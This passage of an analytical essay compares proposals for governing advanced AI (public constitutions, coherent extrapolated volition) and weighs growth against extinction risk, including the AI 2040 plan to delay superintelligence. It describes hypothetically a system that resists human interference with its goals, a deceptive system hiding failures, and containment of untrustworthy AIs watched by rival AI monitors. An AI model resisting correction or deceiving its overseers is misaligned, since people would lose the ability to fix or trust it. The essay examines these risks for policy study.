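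Suppose a constitution has room for ten clauses, and 60% of voters support one set of ten while 40% support another. If it includes the ten clauses with the most votes, the majority chooses all ten. A proportional rule would let the majority choose six and the minority four. This protects dissenters better, as long as the clauses don't contradict each other, as "turn the lights out at 10" and "leave the lights alone" do.

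Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose marking such clauses as contested and printing the minority's version beside the majority's, with equal standing. A system could then present both views, follow the majority's version by default, or ask a person. Keeping the minority's text would also make it available if opinion changed, and would show whether one group kept losing. In their simulations, the process remained stable when half of all citizens acted in bad faith, provided that good-faith members held three-quarters of the committee's seats. They have not tested the process with real people.

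Writing a constitution takes very little effort compared with checking a system's work, so it would hardly affect growth. It may have little other effect, because developers can ignore the result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that the major companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed in 2004 that a superintelligent system should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He called this coherent extrapolated volition. The system would predict the preferences people would reach after a great deal of learning and reflection, whereas a constitution records what people say now and an assistance game lets a machine learn preferences from behaviour.

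The predictions would cover everyone, and the system would act only where they agreed. If most people's improved selves wanted to end a disease and few objected, the system would end it. If they remained divided over the power line, the system would not act. Yudkowsky wanted objections to count for more than support, so that a minority could block an action more easily than a majority could force one through. He also saw the process as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes might replace.

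This caution would protect a dissenter, but she could not appeal if the system predicted that she would eventually drop her objection. Reflection can lead the same person to different conclusions, so the designers would also have to choose which of those conclusions to use. People's wishes might also have very little in common. The effect on economic growth is unknown, since the system would allow as much growth as it predicted people would want.

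Yudkowsky no longer considers this a sensible first target. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that human values are too complicated for developers to build into a system correctly on the first attempt. Mistakes would also be hard to fix, because a system that pursued its best estimate of humanity's wishes would have no reason to let people interfere. He has suggested aiming first for a more limited system that does a specific task and accepts correction, though he thinks that is extremely difficult too.

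### Which proposals depend on obedient systems

If an AI delegate secretly works for its manufacturer, bargaining through it is worse than not bargaining at all. Public constitutions have a similar weakness because they depend on developers being able to train a model to follow a document, an assumption that Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge. People can use an AI mediator before alignment is solved because they read its statements and vote on them, but this protects them less as the mediator becomes more persuasive. They can also buy shares in a company whose AI systems don't obey it, but their shareholder votes would not control those systems.

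| Proposal | Whose wishes count, and how | What protects a dissenter | Effect on growth | Where it breaks | Tried with real people? | Must systems already obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate bargaining | Everyone's, through prices and some votes | Her legal right to refuse | Could raise it | Bluffing, poverty, disloyal delegates | Not at scale | Yes |
| Law-following AI | Voters', through legislation | Constitutional rights | Small cost | Bad or unclear laws | Not as a legal scheme | Yes |
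| Separate jurisdictions | Residents', by moving | The right to leave | Depends on the district | Costly moves, dangers that cross borders | Yes, without superintelligence | The central enforcer must |
| Open global investment | Shareholders', by votes per share | Selling, or appealing to a government | Little cost, perhaps a gain | Unequal wealth, seizure by the host | In part | Not to start, but to give owners control |
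| AI-mediated deliberation | Participants', by ranking statements | A place in the wording | Small if officials use samples | Lost minority views, a biased mediator | Yes, in experiments | Less than the others |
| Public constitutions | Participants', by voting on principles | Minority clauses, in some versions | Almost none | Developers can ignore them | Yes, in one project with about 1,000 people | Yes |
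| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone's predicted wishes | Inaction where wishes conflict | Unknown | Nobody can check the prediction | No | Yes, at the first attempt |

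## How much growth would a slower, controlled path give up?

Nearly all of these arrangements need systems that already obey, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Waiting for better methods before building superintelligent systems would also delay the growth. The loss would depend on whether growth takes off later or happens more slowly.

An economy that doubles every year is 1,024 times larger after ten years, while one that doubles every two years is only 32 times larger. If the faster economy starts a year late, its output at every later date is half what it would have been, but it still reaches every level of output, just a year later. In an economy growing 3% a year, a year's delay lowers output by only about 3%.

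The slower economy eventually catches up if growth has a ceiling. If limits on energy and land stopped both economies at 1,024 times today's output, the faster one would get there in year 10 and the slower one in year 20. People alive in the meantime would bear the loss, and some of them would die before year 20.

Keeping people in charge of each step could lower growth every year. In simulations, RAND compared a world where AI only assists people with one where autonomous systems can replace them completely. The autonomous economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points faster each year. If the economy with assistive AI grew 3% a year, the autonomous one would be 44% larger after ten years. RAND treats the result as an upper bound because it assumes the autonomous systems are safe and aligned.

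### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Charles Jones set out the basic trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction for every year that people use it. They choose a number of years T after which to stop, and maximise

e^(−0.01T) × u(c)

The first term is the probability that humanity survives, and u(c) is the utility, or wellbeing, people get from their level of consumption c by then. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk.

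Jones starts with a year of life worth about six times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose from extinction and gain less from extra consumption. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, the ratio goes up by one for every ten years of 10% growth, so people should stop pursuing this growth after 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, they should stop after about four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%.

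Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare two whole futures. In one, people do without AI that can replace them, and consumption grows 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over all important decisions and consumption grows 30% a year, but with probability p the AI is misaligned and everyone dies at once. A planner acting for humanity maximises

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c(t)) dt

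W adds up the utility of consumption in every future year t, giving later years less weight according to the discount rate ρ. The planner accepts the AI if (1 − p) times W with safe AI exceeds W without AI.

With a discount rate (ρ) of 3% and logarithmic utility, their results imply that welfare (W) is about 692 with safe AI and 378 without it. The planner would therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 378/692, or about 45%. With the higher risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit drops to about one in 100,000.

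The difference comes from the shape of the utility function. With the logarithm, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people are. The more cautious function, 1 − 1/c, never goes above 1. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption, c, in multiples of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Utility under the cautious function is therefore already about 0.99998, so unlimited wealth could add only about 0.00002.

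That starting point seems far too high. If people consumed 100 times the minimum, the planner would accept a risk of about one in 185. With Jones's starting point and the same risk aversion, instant unlimited wealth would be worth a risk of up to one in seven. So diminishing returns to consumption lower the risk worth taking, but the figure of one in 100,000 depends heavily on the assumed starting level of consumption.

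The two futures also leave out a middle path, in which people stay in charge of AI. Growiec and Prettner think that this could raise growth somewhat, but that slow human decisions would prevent explosive growth. They don't calculate how much risk would be worth taking to get such an economy.

### Longer lives and the deaths that delay allows

AI might also help people live longer, which changes the answer more than extra wealth does. An extra year of life doesn't lose value the way a second car does. Suppose people discount the future by 1% a year and have a 1% chance of dying each year. Their future is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of present wellbeing. If AI halved the death rate, their future would be worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years. They would accept up to a 25% risk of immediate death in exchange, even if they got no richer.

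Growiec and Prettner agree that lower mortality would always favour taking the gamble. But they point out that AI might also raise mortality, for example by designing deadly pathogens. They also think misaligned AI is a far greater threat to humanity's survival than the other extinction risks that AI might reduce.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom makes the case for speed by considering only people alive today. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he calculates, people could expect to live about 1,400 years, compared with perhaps 40 more years without it. If the only choice were between superintelligence now and never, developing it now would increase their expected lifespan unless the risk of it killing everyone was above 97%.

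People can also choose to wait, which makes much smaller risks worth avoiding. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay saves more lives than it costs only if it removes an extinction risk of more than 0.75%. Adding a delay to Growiec and Prettner's formula gives similar results for logarithmic utility:

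| Delay | Smallest extinction risk worth removing, counting lives | With logarithmic utility | With their higher risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.75% | 1.3% | about 1 in 2 million |
| 2 years | 1.5% | 2.6% | about 1 in a million |
| 10 years | 7.5% | 12% | about 1 in 230,000 |

The first column leaves out future generations. If they count, the loss from extinction is far greater than the loss of today's population, and the thresholds fall. The thresholds also fall if superintelligence takes years to cure ageing, or if people find cures without it.

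Bostrom concludes that, under many assumptions, developers should move quickly until a system is nearly ready and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Safety researchers could presumably learn more during that pause because they would have the actual system to study. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

### A plan to wait until 2040

The most detailed proposal for a slower path is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors recommend that governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and present a scenario of how it might happen. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the plan's four principles are buying time, making AI research transparent, spreading AI widely, and keeping the progress reversible (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

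In the scenario, an American president offers China a deal in the late 2020s. Neither government trusts the other, so both track the chips that advanced AI requires. According to Astral Codex Ten, few companies design these chips and few factories make them, so the two governments can order them to supply only licensed customers. Inspectors trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, which each country lets the other monitor. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but might take only a year or two to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox report that it would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

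Companies continue to develop and sell AI but must publish how they train it. Governments hold back improvements in algorithms and limit how capable systems may be. The two countries raise that limit together, and other companies and countries catch up with the leaders.

In the mid-2030s, they stop making AI systems more capable once the systems roughly match the best human experts. The AI population still doubles once or twice a year, and economic growth reaches about 85% in 2032–33. Governments then limit growth to one doubling a year by issuing tradable permits for computing power. The limit is partly for security, because if America grew 150% a year and China 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese economy would rise about ninefold in ten years.

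By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend rises 64-fold, from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. An economy that doubles yearly grows only fourfold in two years. The dividend rises with the supply of computing power, and the dollar figures allow for steep falls in prices, so they are a poor guide to how much more people could buy.

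Meanwhile, billions of expert-level AI systems work on alignment. They might be untrustworthy, so people keep them in sealed data centres with connections so slow that copying a system out would take decades. AI systems from rival companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to human monitors.

Around 2040, people become confident enough to hand AI what the plan calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Elected and party leaders still make policy, but an AI system controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to fire them for someone attempting a coup. In the terms introduced earlier, this is a trust handoff but only a partial decision handoff. The plan has superintelligence follow soon afterwards, mainly for the sake of the narrative, but if the AI systems advised waiting until 2100, people should wait.

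### How slow is the slow path?

The slower, controlled path would still be fast by ordinary standards. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote that appears to mean world output would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is an average of 70% a year, while 3% annual growth would raise output by only a third over the decade. The 200-fold figure comes from the project's own economic model, and the weak-link models would predict far less growth.

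The authors expect output would grow even faster without the limits. The plan therefore gives up a lot of growth compared with an uncontrolled boom that goes well, but none compared with what most economists expect. The promised medical advances also weaken Bostrom's case for haste. In Scott Alexander's version, expert-level systems could help to cure cancer by 2035 and might well defeat ageing before superintelligence arrives. If so, most of the deaths Bostrom counts against delay wouldn't happen.

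Alexander's main reason for not waiting 50 years is that the deal might collapse, as arms-control agreements have. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting 10 years but only an 8% chance of lasting 50. A hidden AI project would also have longer to catch up, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let people build dangerous systems with equipment that inspectors couldn't track.

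### What the story assumes

The authors assume that the American government makes good decisions. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". They also assume that AI will soon be able to do nearly all human work and that aligning it is hard. If progress is slow anyway, there is little reason to give anything up for a treaty to slow it down.

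They offer arguments for other parts. They have China act in its own interest, and think it would sign because it shares many of America's fears and, being behind in the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. They estimate how many chips a cheater could hide. They also argue that expert-level AI could help solve alignment while still being weak enough to contain. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers without AI help would probably need more than a decade, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast might need only a few years.

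He and his co-authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and he cites a risk of total catastrophe of about 15% even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions.

He puts the risk of extinction without a delay at 50%. In Growiec and Prettner's formula with logarithmic utility, a ten-year delay that cut this risk to 15% would raise expected wellbeing by about half, even if the economy grew only 1.75% a year during the delay. The plan is clearly worthwhile if his figures are roughly right. But they are judgements, and someone who puts the risk without a delay at 2% would reach the opposite conclusion.

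### Would governments agree to it?

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi lists the ten most common objections he found, starting with the claims that America and China would never make the deal. He replies that anyone who believes this should look for an alternative. That is a fair challenge to other planners, but it is not evidence that the deal is likely, and Plan A largely concedes the objection in its own estimate.

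A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raises a more specific objection, asking why the American government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies. Politicians who thought superintelligence was near and dangerous would be unlikely to leave it in private hands, and voters who dislike the companies might support a takeover. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project says it is especially uncertain about the part of its story that deals with American domestic governance.

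Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, criticises its emphasis on a race with China. He expects disruption at home to matter more. According to Zvi, Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, replied that people in Washington already think in terms of a race and a plan has to acknowledge that. Ngo also finds it hard to tell which events the authors want and which they include for realism. He would prefer a slower handoff, and Zvi says the authors would too.

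Other readers worry about the harm a slowdown would do if superintelligence is further off than the plan assumes. Alexander writes that if AI is on course to produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is mistaken about everything and the plan hardly matters. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replies that it would matter, because the slowdown would delay those inventions for no benefit. Zvi accepts that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan.

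### Could anyone enforce it?

The project estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the deal began. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* worries that even a small share would be enough. The middle estimate equals 1.5 million leading chips of 2023, enough, by the commenter's figures, to run at least 1.5 million simulated human brains. A reply points out that this figure doesn't allow for inspectors finding the secret project later. It adds that the plan limits algorithms more than computing power because a secret project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre.

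This creates a different danger, which Tom Davidson compares to dry tinder. The world would accumulate huge numbers of chips, and only a treaty would stop people from using them to build superintelligence. If the treaty failed, a new race could begin with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as the old one. Under the proposal, the data centres built since the deal would then be destroyed, and each country would be able to destroy the other's if necessary.

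That answer conflicts with the growth the plan promises. By 2037 those data centres would be doing most of the work in an economy where 8% of Americans have jobs, and the dividend would depend on them. Destroying them would stop that work when the economy no longer had its earlier means of doing it. The threat might still deter cheating, but carrying it out wouldn't return anyone to the world before the deal. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version that limits chips more and algorithms less, which would be easier to enforce and leave fewer chips available for a rapid AI buildup if the deal failed. Growth in the 2030s would presumably also be lower.

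A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks restrictions on data centres will fail because someone will publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligent system on modest hardware. So the commenter wants to restrict what researchers may publish. Defenders of the plan reply that it already slows work on algorithms, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy could also leave both governments with an efficient algorithm that each could run without the other knowing.

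Nate Soares, a longtime researcher on the dangers of AI, likes the vision but doubts that the alignment work would succeed. He expects people and AI systems working together to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He would prefer a complete shutdown of the research, and hopes that trying the plan might produce enough evidence to persuade leaders to choose one. The project considers a shutdown a serious option, but thinks support for it would be harder to win and keep.

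### Who would hold the power?

Some critics say that government control over computing power would lead to dictatorship. Kokotajlo replies that the greater threat comes from a few company heads, or one president, commanding armies of AI systems that nobody else can match. Under the plan, many companies in many countries would have equally capable systems, and everyone could see what values developers had trained into them. Each country would regulate its own companies while other countries checked, so there would be no world regulator.

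Publishing how companies train their systems would make it harder to plant hidden loyalties in them. But the American and Chinese governments would still decide together who could have chips, how capable AI could become and how fast economies could grow. Alexander describes other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observers. Those countries, with about four-fifths of the world's people, could inspect a great deal but would have almost no power to stop or dismiss anyone. Chinese citizens couldn't vote out their own government either.

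The handoff in 2040 adds to this problem. An AI system that refuses to launch missiles for a coup leader is useful, but people would have only a few years between first trusting such systems and depending on them. Governments could decide on the handoff before most citizens understood it.

### An extra year or two

Dario Amodei asked for much less in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted "an extra year or two" before the most powerful systems arrive. His three steps were to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, have companies coordinate the pace of progress, and seek cooperation between countries.

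By the logarithmic calculation above, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 2.6 percentage points. Many people who work on AI think the total risk is several times higher than that, though a short delay might remove only part of it. The delay would also reduce growth only modestly at first, because businesses could go on adopting the AI they already had. Kokotajlo thinks that today's systems, even without further improvement, would transform the economy over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

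Two years might not be enough. Kokotajlo thinks solving alignment will probably take more than a year, partly because developers may have to stop several times and start again with a different design. A deceptive system could also hide a failure until it was too late to correct. If he is right, a short pause followed by a race would postpone the danger without removing much of it. Such a pause could still be a first step towards a longer one. He suggests that America regulate its own companies first, for example by reserving 80% of their computing power for customers and leaving 20% for research, and then invite China to do the same. He expects the American rules to slow China too, because much of its progress builds on American work.

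### Is growth the wrong aim?

All these calculations treat lost growth as a cost. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption for wealthy countries. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which would judge an economy by wellbeing, equality and environmental damage instead of output. In this view, once people can meet their needs, more income does little for them, but producing it still uses energy and materials.

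They doubt that AI would solve this by making production more efficient. When a product takes less energy to make, factories usually make more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. An economy that doubled every year would have to halve the energy used per unit of output every year to keep total energy use constant. After ten years, it would have to use 99.9% less energy per unit.

O'Neill and colleagues would therefore cap resource use and replace maximising with "satisficing", which means aiming for enough and then stopping. They define "enough" using a diagram called the Doughnut, whose inner edge marks what everyone needs and outer edge marks what the planet can withstand. They also prefer AI tools under human direction to agents that act alone. They would not worry much about RAND's 3.8 percentage points of lost growth, at least in rich countries.

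The cautious utility function supports part of their argument. For someone who consumes 100 times the survival minimum, doubling consumption raises utility, 1 − 1/c, from 0.99 to 0.995. For someone at twice the minimum, it raises utility from 0.5 to 0.75, a gain 50 times as large. On this measure, rich countries could give up much of their growth while losing little utility, but poor countries could not. Sharing existing wealth could also help the poor, as O'Neill and colleagues propose, though it would need political support that growth does not.

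Their claim that advanced AI developed in a growth-seeking economy would be trained to pursue exponential growth is weaker. Developers train systems on tasks such as writing code and answering questions, not on national output. Competition for profit affects which tasks they choose and how much they test, but a government that wanted growth could still regulate both.

A country that stopped at "enough" would also lose influence to countries that didn't, unless they accepted the same caps. Post-growth economists would then need an enforceable international agreement, much as Kokotajlo does, and somebody would also have to decide how much is enough. Residents who asked a superintelligent system to double their region's energy supply evidently thought they didn't have enough yet, and a planner who overruled them would replace their present choice with a judgement about what they need.
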